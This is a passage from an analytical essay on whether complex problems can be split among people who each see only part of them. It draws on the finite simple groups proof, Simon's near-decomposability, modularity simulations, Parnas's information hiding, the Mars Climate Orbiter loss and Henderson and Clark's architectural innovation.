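The classification of the finite simple groups is a harder case, because mathematicians have no second experiment to compare it with. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) report in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that no individual has read the entire proof. Its length is also uncertain. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, first estimated it at 5,000 to 10,000 pages and later, with two colleagues, at 10,000 to 15,000. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives about 20,000.

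Nobody was in charge of the hundred or so contributors, but in 1971 Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan that guided the later work. By one estimate, about a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview. Even Gorenstein admitted, in a published review of one long paper in the proof, that he had not read the argument in complete detail, and he later told an interviewer that the referee had been unable to follow it either. So a few people knew roughly how the parts fitted together, but they had to accept some of the parts on trust.

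Group theorists knew that many of the papers contained mistakes. They called these "local errors" and thought that experts could fix them with existing methods. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that only the community as a whole could do this, since no one person had all the expertise. They also note that the line between local and serious errors is unclear.

Gorenstein argued that the proof was nevertheless sound because so many people had worked on these groups, from such different directions, that somebody would have come across any group missing from the list. This reasoning can be powerful. If 50 people each have an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that all of them miss it is about half a percent. But the chances are not independent if everyone assumes that the same colleague has dealt with the matter, and having many people helps only if they are actually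 looking.

Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof classifying the finite simple groups to February 1981, but the part covering the quasithin groups rested on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full proof of that part only in 2004. The list of groups did not need changing, but for more than twenty years anyone who relied on the announcement was relying on a proof that did not exist. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a result that nobody could check, at least before mathematicians could consider having machines check proofs. It is also the case in which a serious gap lasted longest.

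Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think the group theorists did know the proof by 2004, but only *between them*. Each contributor understood some of the parts, and a few people at the center knew how the parts connected. On this view, a community can have knowledge without having anything like a mind of its own, so the view avoids some of the difficulties in the debate between Bird and Lackey.

The contributors also relied on much that was never published. They met often, sent one another unpublished drafts and exchanged graduate students. Mathematicians outside this circle found it hard to contribute. Some results that everyone considered well known had never been published. This counts against treating the classification as a success by people who worked separately and communicated only through written results.

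It also suggests that Bird's standard for knowledge, that a result be available to anyone who looks it up, is too weak for a proof like this one. Since the early 1980s, a small group has been writing a shorter, unified second version, which they expect to fill 3,000 to 4,000 pages. They want to correct errors and clarify how the parts connect, but they also worry about time. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said in 2015. The original papers would still be in the library, but perhaps nobody could repair them.

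## Near-decomposability: when a problem can be split

Premise 2 is that organizations succeed by dividing a problem into parts that people can work on with a limited view of the rest. Some problems divide this way much more easily than others. The organization theorist Herbert Simon gave the standard explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which introduces it with a parable about two watchmakers.

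### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, and when the phone rings he loses only the assembly he is working on.

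Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Simon estimates that Tempus then takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. He gets there by combining three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies.
- Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts on average, against 5).
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, because he finishes only about 44 in a million while Hora finishes nine in ten.

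The true figure is closer to 2,000. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each addition, the expected number of additions before *k* of them succeed in a row is

((1 − *p*)^−*k* − 1) / *p*.

For Tempus, *k* is 1,000 and the formula gives about 2.3 million additions per watch. For Hora, *k* is 10, which gives 10.6 additions per assembly and about 1,170 per watch. Simon's estimate is higher because he counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the number Hora loses when the phone rings, although nine attempts in ten succeed and each of those takes ten additions.

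This correction matters less than the interruption rate. With one interruption per thousand additions, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast as Tempus. With no interruptions he is slower, because joining the subassemblies brings his total to 1,110 additions.

The parable also assumes that stable subassemblies exist. If ten parts held together only once the other 990 were in place, Hora would be no better off than Tempus.

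Simon says that in problem solving, a partial result that people can recognize as progress plays the role of a stable subassembly. He imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error would take 50 billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Ten people could then take a dial each. Without the clicks, this would achieve nothing, because nobody could tell when their dial was right.

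### Rooms and cubicles

The parts of most real systems affect one another at least a little, so Simon relies on near-decomposability, a weaker property than independence. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the cubicles within each room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature.

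Here is a small version with invented numbers. Room A contains cubicles A1 and A2, and room B contains B1 and B2. A1 shares a wall with B1, and A2 with B2. Each entry gives how many degrees per hour one cubicle's temperature moves toward another's for each degree of difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | – | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
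| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | – |

Suppose A1 starts at 30°C, A2 and B1 at 20°C, and B2 at 10°C. After five hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.5°C and both in room B at about 15.5°C. After a week, the whole building is within 0.2°C of 20°C.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent parts plus a simpler system with one variable for each part. Two results follow:

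1. In the short run, each part behaves almost as if the others were not there. If room B had started ten degrees warmer, the cubicles in room A would have been at 25°C after five hours instead of 24.5°C.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only through aggregates. Room A's average temperature depends on room B's average, and it makes no difference which of B's cubicles started out warmer. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building from then on.

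These results are approximate, but Courtois (1971) explains in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models* that they will meet any given standard of accuracy if the links between parts are weak enough.

This suggests that someone working on one part may need only a short summary of the others, which is encouraging for premise 2. But the theorems describe how a system changes over time under fixed linear rules. They do not guarantee that people who solve each part separately will end up with a good solution to the whole. Ignoring a weak link in the building for an hour causes a small error, but overlooking one connection in a machine can stop it from working.

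A fully decomposable system would have zeros everywhere outside the two rooms. The rooms would never reach a common temperature, and they could be studied as two separate buildings. Handing out photographs in the charm experiment came close to this. Near-decomposability is also different from a chain of command. Simon uses "hierarchy" for any system made of parts within parts, whether or not it has a boss, and he identifies the parts of a social system by who interacts with whom. A company can have strict lines of authority and still give its departments highly interdependent work.

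Simon admits that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thinks such systems are still common in nature, because complex forms evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate ones. This explanation is plausible for cells and organisms, but it is little help in judging whether a newly posed problem can be split.

He also finds near-decomposability in organizations, where most people deal with only a few colleagues and departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms. However, this is evidence about who talks to whom, not about whose work is connected. Two departments with closely connected work may hardly talk, which is a fault in the organization.

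### Who finds the split?

In Simon's building, the walls are already in place. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi examine what happens when people have to choose how to divide a problem.

In their model, a solution is a string of *N* components, each set to 0 or 1, and all 2^*N* possible strings are ranked from best to worst. Whoever divides the work sorts the components into blocks. Starting from some string, the searchers change one block at a time and keep a change only if the whole string ranks at least as high as before. They stop when no change within a single block would improve the string's rank.

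Two components are enough to show how this goes wrong. Suppose an aircraft can have a light or a powerful engine and a small or a large wing, with these (invented) scores for overall performance:

| | Small wing | Large wing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light engine | 6 | 3 |
| Powerful engine | 2 | 10 |

The company builds the light engine with the small wing. The engine team tries a powerful engine, sees the score fall to 2 and goes back. The wing team tries a large wing, sees the score fall to 3 and goes back too. Each team is right to reject its own change, but the company stays at 6 when it could reach 10 by making both changes. Marengo and Dosi show that the same thing can happen with any number of components. If the second-best string differs from the best one in every position, only searchers who can change everything at once are sure to find the best.

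With three components, it can matter which two the same person handles. Marengo and Dosi give an example in which the strings rank, from best to worst, 100, 010, 110, 011, 001, 000, 111, 101. Three people with one component each can get stuck at 010. If one person takes the first two components and another takes the third, they can reach 100 from any starting point. Either of the other pairings can leave them stuck at 010. People who haven't seen the ranking have no way to tell which pairing works.

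Marengo and Dosi also claim that computing the best division of a problem is harder than solving the problem. Their procedure for finding that division illustrates why. It begins with a ranking of every string, so anyone who can use it already has the solution at the top of the list. With 30 components, the list has more than a billion entries. The procedure then tries the finest division, checks whether the best string can be reached from all the others, and merges blocks until it can be.

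This claim is less of a problem for premise 2 than it looks, because it is about a division that guarantees the best answer, found by people who start out knowing nothing about the problem. People have usually seen something similar before, and Simon counts previous experience as one of the two things that make problem solving more than blind search. People also settle for good solutions, and Marengo and Dosi find that searchers who accept slightly less than the best can use much finer divisions. Each time the largest block shrinks by one component, the expected search time halves.

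When a problem is divided more finely, people explore fewer of the possible solutions. For example, if a problem has 12 components with two possible settings each, 12 people who each control one component can try a total of 12 alternatives to any starting configuration. Four people who each control three components can try 28, and one person who controls all 12 can try 4,095.

Marengo and Dosi simulated both extremes on a problem of this size that could not be divided without loss. The 12 separate searchers were ahead for the first 180 rounds, but they soon got stuck. The undivided search eventually passed them and found the best solution some time after round 3,000. Marengo and Dosi conclude that strong competition tends to favour firms that divide their work too finely, because a slower firm may not survive long enough to benefit from its better search.

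They also found, less expectedly, that as they changed which solutions were best more often, organizations that didn't divide the work at all took over, even on problems whose components were completely independent. Only these organizations could make large jumps, which give a better chance of escaping from a very bad position.

### Teams that see only their own part

Everyone in Marengo and Dosi's model can tell whether a change has helped the whole. In a real project, a team often sees only how its own part is doing. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated that situation in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004).

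Their imaginary firms face 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fall into five groups of six, with strong interactions inside each group and weak links between groups. The firms don't know this grouping. They divide the decisions into equal modules, each assigned to one team, and the number of modules ranges from one to 30. In each period, every team considers reversing one randomly chosen decision and does so if its own module would perform better. A firm's performance is the average contribution of its 30 decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a random design scores about 0.5.

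| Modules | Average performance after 100 periods |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 5 (the true division) | 0.680 |
| 30 | between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Firms with 30 modules hardly improved after the tenth period. Their performance kept going up and down because each team's improvements upset the others' work. This can happen with only two teams. Suppose one team's part works best when the two settings match, and the other's works best when they differ. The first team changes its setting to match, the second changes its own to differ, and so on forever. Paying the teams better wouldn't stop this, because both are already trying to do good work.

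Ethiraj and Levinthal warn that too few modules cause the opposite problem, in which a firm settles early on a poor design. A single team considering all 30 decisions makes only one change per period, and it rejects any change that lowers the overall score, even one that might lead to a better design later. A little disturbance from other teams can move a firm away from such a poor design.

However, their figures suggest that this danger is small. The single-module firms were slower, but by period 1,000 they had reached 0.685, slightly above the level at which the five-module firms had levelled off. Getting the number of modules slightly wrong also did little harm, since firms with three or six modules did about as well as those with five. Ethiraj and Levinthal therefore advise designers who are unsure to err on the side of too few modules.

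That advice held when ten firms could also copy one another's better modules. It failed only when firms did nothing but copy, and then too many modules were better than too few.

The model also makes integration look worse than it needs to, because even a firm with a single module can reverse only one decision at a time. Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, compared it with a rival model that performed better, and traced a significant part of the rival's advantage to changing several decisions together. They also found that judging changes by the whole organization's performance must be combined with these larger changes. The aircraft company's two teams, for example, could both see the overall score but still got stuck because neither could change the engine and the wing at once.

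Intel's Itanium chip is a real example of modules interfering with one another. In a press account that Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, a project team of up to 500 people split into groups, each working on one piece without knowing how the pieces would fit together. When a manager first combined the modules in 1996, the design was far too big to manufacture economically. Intel solved this by switching to a new manufacturing process. Engineers then found that speeding up slow signals in one module often disrupted others, and a single change could create work for several hundred people. Intel eventually produced the chip, but the groups had to learn a good deal about one another's work.

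### How people divide a task that is new to them

Nobody can compute the best division in advance, so it matters how people divide work in practice. In *Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2015) gave 16 groups of four students two mechanical models to build from Meccano, a construction toy of metal strips and screws. Each group had five minutes to plan each model with the instructions and 45 minutes to build it. Another 16 students planned the work alone, for imaginary recruits.

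Both models took about 20 steps to assemble and had a similar number of parts. One could be divided into several subassemblies, while the other was mostly a single body built up step by step.

People can divide such work by object or by activity. If a group building a chair divides the work by object, one person makes the legs, another the seat and another the back. If it divides the work by activity, one person cuts all the wood, another sands it and another varnishes it. The researchers expected people to prefer dividing by object, because objects are easier to picture and talk about. The groups did, proposing an average of 3.81 object-based clusters of tasks and 0.56 activity-based ones. People planning alone had the same preference, but it was weaker (2.91 against 0.78).

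Dividing by object made sense for the model with separate subassemblies. On the other model, most groups included at least some division by activity, and they had an average of 4.67 steps left when time ran out, compared with 8 for the four groups that divided purely by object. Four groups are very few, and groups chose their own method, so those four may have been worse at planning. But a follow-up suggests that people had not weighed the options carefully. When the researchers added a one-line description of each activity to the instructions, people planning alone shifted toward dividing by activity for both models.

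The students also had an easier job than most people who divide up a new problem. Their instructions already listed every step in order, so they only had to decide who would do what. Even then, they tended to choose the division that was easiest to see.

When planning the second model, every group also began by trying to fit the work to the subgroups it had used for the first. All eight groups that moved on to the model with separate subassemblies kept those subgroups. They identified an average of 4.5 objects that people could build separately, enough for each of the four members to work alone, but divided into only 2.75 subgroups on average. Of the eight groups that moved on to the model that was harder to split, only one kept its subgroups.

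## Information hiding and interfaces between parts

When people split a problem, they also have to decide how much each worker needs to know about the other parts. If each worker needs to know nearly everything, the split saves little effort. The computer scientist David Parnas, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), showed how much this can vary between two ways of dividing the same small program.

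### One program, divided twice

Parnas's program makes an index of lines of text, such as book titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end until every word has been first. For example, "Origin of species" also gives "of species origin" and "species origin of". The program does this for every line and prints the results in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title by any word in it.

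The first version has one module for each step of the processing. The input module stores the lines in memory, with the characters packed four to a machine word. The shifting module makes a table of where each shifted line begins, the alphabetizing module makes a sorted copy of that table, and the output module prints the index from it. A fifth module runs the others in order. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the work this way because they had been trained to start from a flowchart.

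In the second version, one module stores the lines, and no other module accesses the stored text directly. A programmer who needs a character requests it by position, such as the third character of the second word of line 7. The shifting module returns characters from the shifted lines in the same way, and the alphabetizing module returns the shifted line at a given place in alphabetical order. Separate modules again handle input, output and overall control.

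Parnas then went through five changes that somebody might later want to make:

| Change | Modules affected in the first version | Modules affected in the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping every line in memory | All | Line storage |
| Stop packing characters four to a word | All | Line storage |
| Store shifted lines in full, without a table of positions | Shifting, alphabetizing, output | Shifting |
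| Sort entries as they are needed, not all at once | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizing |

In the second version, each module hides a design decision from the others, a principle he called information hiding. He advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to give each its own module.

The two versions can use the same storage format and algorithms, so the finished programs might run exactly the same instructions. The versions differ in how they divide responsibility and in how much each programmer has to know. In the first, whoever writes the output module must understand something about input, shifting and sorting, whereas in the second that person needs to know only which requests the other modules will handle. This makes evidence on premise 2 harder to find, because a successful product doesn't show how much its makers had to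 know about one another's work.

Parnas's comparison rests on one example, a program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two, and he chose the five changes himself. He also admitted a mistake in his second version. He had specified the order of the shifted lines, which the other modules did not need, and so ruled out a shifting module that produces the lines already in alphabetical order. If he could reveal too much in a program this small, designers of large systems will surely do it too.

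### Small parts and independent parts

A module is a part of a system assigned to one person or team, who can work on it without knowing how the other parts work inside. An interface is what the people working on one part must know about another part for the two to work together. It includes anything they rely on, written down or not, such as the units of a number or the order in which items arrive.

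Making parts small doesn't necessarily make them independent. Each piece of Parnas's first version is short and simple, yet the person writing it has to follow what the other pieces are doing. Parnas also noted that a program can be hierarchical, with each part using only the parts below it, and still have important design decisions spread across its interfaces.

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) measures how independent a system's parts are by their "propagation cost", the average share of the system that a change to one part could affect, directly or through a chain of other parts. Each part counts as affecting itself.

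Suppose a system has six parts, A to F, with five direct links between them. If A uses each of the other five, a change to B can affect only B and A. Adding up the number of parts that a change to each part can affect gives 11 out of a possible 36, a propagation cost of 31%. If instead A uses B, B uses C and so on down to F, a change to F can affect all six parts. The total rises to 21, a propagation cost of 58%, with the same number of links.

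The same thing happens in real software. MacCormack and colleagues compared two spreadsheet programs that each had about 1.5% of the possible direct links between files. In the one with slightly fewer links, a change to one file could affect an average of 54% of the files, directly or indirectly (its propagation cost), compared with 24% in the other. The number of colleagues a worker deals with directly can therefore be a poor guide to how far that worker's mistakes will spread.

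### Decisions that everyone must accept

Parnas's programmers could work separately only after someone had settled which requests each module would handle. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School called such decisions design rules in their 2000 book of that name. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, which presents an example from the book, contrasts design rules with hidden decisions, which don't affect anyone working on other modules. In the index program, the form of a request is a design rule, while how characters are packed is a hidden decision.

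Their main case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. Before System/360, engineers had to design each new computer from scratch, according to Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000). IBM decided that all the processors in the new family would run the same programs, so customers could change machines without rewriting their software.

Baldwin describes the consequences in a later retrospective on the book. Other firms began selling devices that plugged into the connection points IBM had designed for its own equipment. They did not need IBM's permission, and some ended up in long lawsuits with it, so they probably did not rely on its engineers for advice. By 1980, more than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems.

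Engineers at IBM's competitors built parts that worked with an IBM machine even though they could see only its interface, which is good evidence for premise 2. But IBM's designers had first set the rules for the interface while considering the whole family of machines.

Design rules also let people accept or reject each part separately. Suppose engineers redesign all ten parts of a machine, and each new part is equally likely to make the machine one point better or one point worse. They gain 1.2 points on average if they must keep or discard the whole redesign, but 5 if they can keep only the parts that help. The advantage disappears if nobody can test a part on its own, as with Simon's safe whose dials do not click when set correctly.

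To write the rules, somebody has to find out which decisions affect which others. Baldwin says this usually means interviewing the people who do the work, who may not realize what they know. Most companies skip this mapping and let the connections show up later as bugs and delays. The mapping also requires a process that is already running, or at least a detailed design, which is a serious limitation for factored cognition because it is supposed to work on problems that nobody has solved before.

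*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) uses the term "premature modularization" for dividing work before anyone understands the connections between its parts. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford tried to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to its suppliers. Ford moved fast and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

Even explicit rules may not be enough. Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. The second time, they met face to face and talked by phone every day, and the design worked.

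### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of System/360, is known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that *n* people form

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, and any pair may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950, so a tenfold increase in staff brings 110 times as many possible conversations.

Interfaces can greatly reduce this number. If the 100 people work in ten teams of ten, there are 450 pairs within the teams. If each pair of teams also needs one line of communication, that adds 45, for a total of 495. A newcomer who joins one of these teams has ten colleagues to keep up with instead of 100.

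The saving lasts only while the interfaces stay the same. If the ten teams had divided their work as in Parnas's first version, a change to how they stored data would require all of them to confer again. New staff also help little if the project is late because nobody has settled the design rules. In both cases Brooks's law applies in full, even if the organization chart divides people neatly into teams.

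### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, as it was due to enter orbit around Mars. *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, from JPL, which managed the mission, reported that one team had used English units and another metric. A written interface specification had required metric units, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

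The spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to keep its flywheels within their working range. After each firing, software on the ground calculated the push and recorded it in pound-seconds. Each program's arithmetic was correct for the unit it used, but the navigators' software read the numbers as newton-seconds, as the specification required, and so underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

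The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. A later reconstruction put it at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not survive below 80 km.

The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. A test with a push of known size would have exposed the mistake without either team learning how the other's software worked. So far, this evidence supports checking interfaces more carefully rather than sharing more knowledge.

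But the navigators also lacked information that a units check would not have revealed. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight on the lopsided solar array kept turning the spacecraft. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft over every day, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The extra firings made the units error far more damaging.

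The navigators noticed a problem within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999. They had trouble identifying it, partly because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so tracking could not measure it directly. The spacecraft also calculated the effects of the firings itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought comparing these results with the files early on might have revealed the error.

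People can safely ignore what lies behind an interface while it works, but they may need to know a good deal about it to find out why the interface has failed. The investigators recommended better checks and more face-to-face contact between teams on NASA's next Mars mission.

### Do products copy the organizations that make them?

The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organizations design systems whose structure copies their own communication patterns. He recalls that the Harvard Business Review had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Brooks later cited the paper in *The Mythical Man-Month* and named the idea Conway's law.

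Conway reasoned that two parts seldom work together unless their designers have communicated to agree on an interface. If two groups never talk, their parts are unlikely to work together, even if the product needs them to. Managers who divide people into groups are therefore making some of the technical decisions, perhaps before anyone understands the problem.

MacCormack and colleagues tested this on five kinds of software. For each, they compared a product from a large, scattered group of volunteers with a similar one from a small, close-knit team, usually in a company. The volunteers' product had the lower propagation cost every time. For personal finance software, it was 8%, compared with 47% for the team's product. If the type of organization made no difference, the volunteers' product would have the lower propagation cost in all five comparisons about 3% of the time.

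The cause is less clear, because the sample included volunteer projects only if they were large and widely used. Volunteers may have avoided projects with tangled code, and those projects would then never have grown large enough to be included.

Causation can also run the other way, with people arranging to talk to whoever their work depends on. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether technical connections match organizational ties such as communication, shared offices or a common employer. Sixty-eight of these were descriptive, meaning that they looked for a match without asking whether it helped:

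| Setting | Strong match | Partial match | No match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms and industries (50 studies) | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Open collaborative projects (18 studies) | 28% | 17% | 56% |

Colfer and Baldwin explain the match between a firm's organization and the structure of its product as a way to save scarce attention. Connected tasks keep producing problems that people have to solve together, so it helps for those people to work closely and ignore most of what happens elsewhere. In open projects, mostly software, digital tools let contributors see and change the work directly, so they can coordinate without such close ties. Their products can still be highly modular, as MacCormack and colleagues found, even though contributors do not each keep to one module.

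The figure for open projects is weak evidence because it comes from ten studies, one of which Colfer and Baldwin label as flawed. The figure for firms is stronger evidence, but it supports only part of premise 2. It suggests that people in different modules can work with little contact. People within a module usually talk a great deal, so the unit that works with a limited view is often a whole team rather than one person.

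The other 74 studies examined how well organizations performed. Among those on firms, organizations without a match did well in 13 cases and badly in 10, so a match is not essential. All ten failures involved premature modularization. In 20 further cases, firms divided the tasks along technical lines but made sure that people knew about more than their own task, and all 20 did well. Researchers like to study successful firms, so this record probably overstates how well the approach works. Still, many of the firms that divided their work successfully let people know more than strict information hiding would allow.

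## How an established division of work blocks new designs

In the Meccano experiment, every group that planned a second model began by trying to reuse the subgroups from its first. Firms can keep the same division of work for decades, and it comes to affect what their engineers notice as well as who does what. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains why this can ruin a firm even if its engineers know the parts of a product better than anyone else.

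### Changing the parts and changing how they fit

Their example is a company that makes large electric ceiling fans. Its engineers need component knowledge, which is knowledge of individual parts such as the motor, the blade and the controls. They also need architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts fit together. An innovation can make either kind obsolete, or both, or neither:

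| | Links between parts stay the same | Links between parts change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Basic idea of each part stays the same** | Incremental: a better fan blade | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Basic ideas of the parts change** | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

Suppose the company starts making portable fans. Its engineers already know how to make motors, blades and controls. A ceiling fan's motor sits out of sight behind insulation, but a portable fan's motor shares a small housing with the blade. The size of the motor now affects the size of the blade and how much air the fan can move, and the weight of the housing may affect how well the blade works.

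Central air conditioning would be a bigger change, but the company would know that it needed people who understand compressors and refrigerants. Its managers could easily mistake the portable fan for a small version of what they already sell.

Xerox had this kind of trouble in the mid-1970s, when competitors brought out smaller, more reliable copiers. The new machines needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies, but the company still took almost eight years to produce a competitive model and lost half its market share in that time.

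### How a design gets into an organization's habits

When a product is new, firms try many ways of putting it together. Early carmakers used gasoline, electric and steam engines, and some cars had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once most of an industry settles on one design, firms compete by improving the parts, and their engineers stop studying other ways to combine them. Henderson and Clark argue that architectural knowledge then persists mainly as habit.

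Some of these habits concern who talks to whom. The fan company's motor and blade groups meet every week because their parts affect each other. Other habits filter information. The people who design the controls learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but not what it is made of, so they ignore news about materials. Engineers also have habits for solving problems. When asked for a quieter fan, they look first at the motor and the housing, because that has worked before.

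People can work with a limited view largely because of these habits. The control designers can ignore materials because the company once learned that materials don't matter to their work. But if a new design makes materials matter, the filter will remove the news they need to find that out. The motor and blade groups will keep meeting every week, perhaps about the wrong things, and there will be no meeting to discuss a new link between the blade and the housing. The company may not discover the problem until the product fails.

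People may not know what their usual methods depend on. In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers used their usual methods to design a hood from a new steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why".

Even after an established firm recognizes the problem, it has to learn the new links while some of the old ones still hold, and its managers may find it hard to tell which habits to drop. A new firm can organize itself around the new design from the start.

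### Kasper and the "copy"

Henderson and Clark tested their theory on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to make computer chips. An aligner positions a patterned mask over a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, then shines light through the mask to transfer the pattern. Chipmakers may repeat this up to twenty times on one wafer, and each layer has to line up with the one before.

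The study took two years. It covered the research costs and sales of every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, along with interviews with more than a hundred people. Henderson and Clark sent each firm's history to the people they had interviewed about it, who checked it for mistakes. The basic technologies hardly changed over the period, but four new generations of aligner changed how the parts had to work together. A different firm led each generation:

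| Generation | How it transfers the pattern | Leader's share of sales to 1986 | An earlier leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact aligner | Mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Mask sits just above the wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors project the image while scanning | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image, one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
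| Second stepper | Larger lens, with alignment at each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

In nearly every case, the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation and had little to show for it.

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. That year it became the first firm to sell one that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, which reduces damage to the mask and contamination of the wafer. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets this gap matters little, because the mask and the wafer touch while the light is on. In a proximity aligner, which keeps them apart, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and angle, parallel to the wafer. Its stability depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

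Kasper's engineers made only slight changes to their existing mechanism. The modified mechanism was not accurate or stable enough, and customers rarely used the machines in proximity mode. When customers complained, Kasper blamed many of the problems on wafer-processing errors. Such errors had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners, so this was a reasonable first guess, but Kasper did little to test it.

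A team at Kasper then examined Canon's proximity aligner and concluded that it was merely a copy of Kasper's own. The team had judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners, under which a better gap mechanism mattered little. Kasper's sales kept falling, and it left the industry in 1981.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers made a different mistake about steppers. They correctly predicted how fast each component would improve, but failed to predict how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would work together. GCA's engineers, too, at first called Nikon's stepper a copy. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine, and GCA, which divided its engineers by component, had few people responsible for how the components fitted together.

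Henderson and Clark already had their theory when they chose this industry, partly because it offered several examples. Its four changes of leader in four generations are therefore better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they do. A leader could also lose its position without a new generation of machines. Kulicke and Soffa, the first successful maker, had lost its lead by 1974 to Cobilt and Kasper, which sold the same type of machine. Kasper also had other problems, including trouble with high-volume manufacturing and several changes of top management. But none of this explains why skilled engineers could examine a better machine and conclude that it was only a copy.

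### The mirroring trap

Most firms match their organization to the structure of their product. A firm that closely fits its current design may be unable to see or respond to a new one that cuts across its departments, a problem Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap. They found five studies of the trap and 21 in which firms with a close match did well. One of the five is Henderson and Clark's, so only the other four are independent evidence.

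Two of those four covered chemicals, steel and pharmaceuticals. People in these industries communicated and solved problems in ways that had developed around an older technology, which kept them from noticing innovations that crossed departmental boundaries. In another case, the problem affected the whole US building industry. Building work there is split among many specialist firms, which have been unable to adopt innovations that would require several of them to change together.

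A new design may also need less division of work than the old one. When the Japanese company Shimano introduced a bicycle drivetrain designed as a single system, demand for separately made parts collapsed and the specialist firms left the market, even if they made the best parts of their kind.

### Firms that know more than they make

The last of the five studies, in which design flaws grounded two fleets of aircraft, comes from a line of research on how firms can avoid the trap. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm*, studied aircraft engine control systems. They argue that firms with complex products need to know more than their own manufacturing requires. One reason is that technologies improve at different speeds, so parts that once suited each other may stop doing so. Another is that parts can affect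 one another in ways nobody predicted. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, give the laptop as an example of uneven progress, because processors have improved much faster than batteries.

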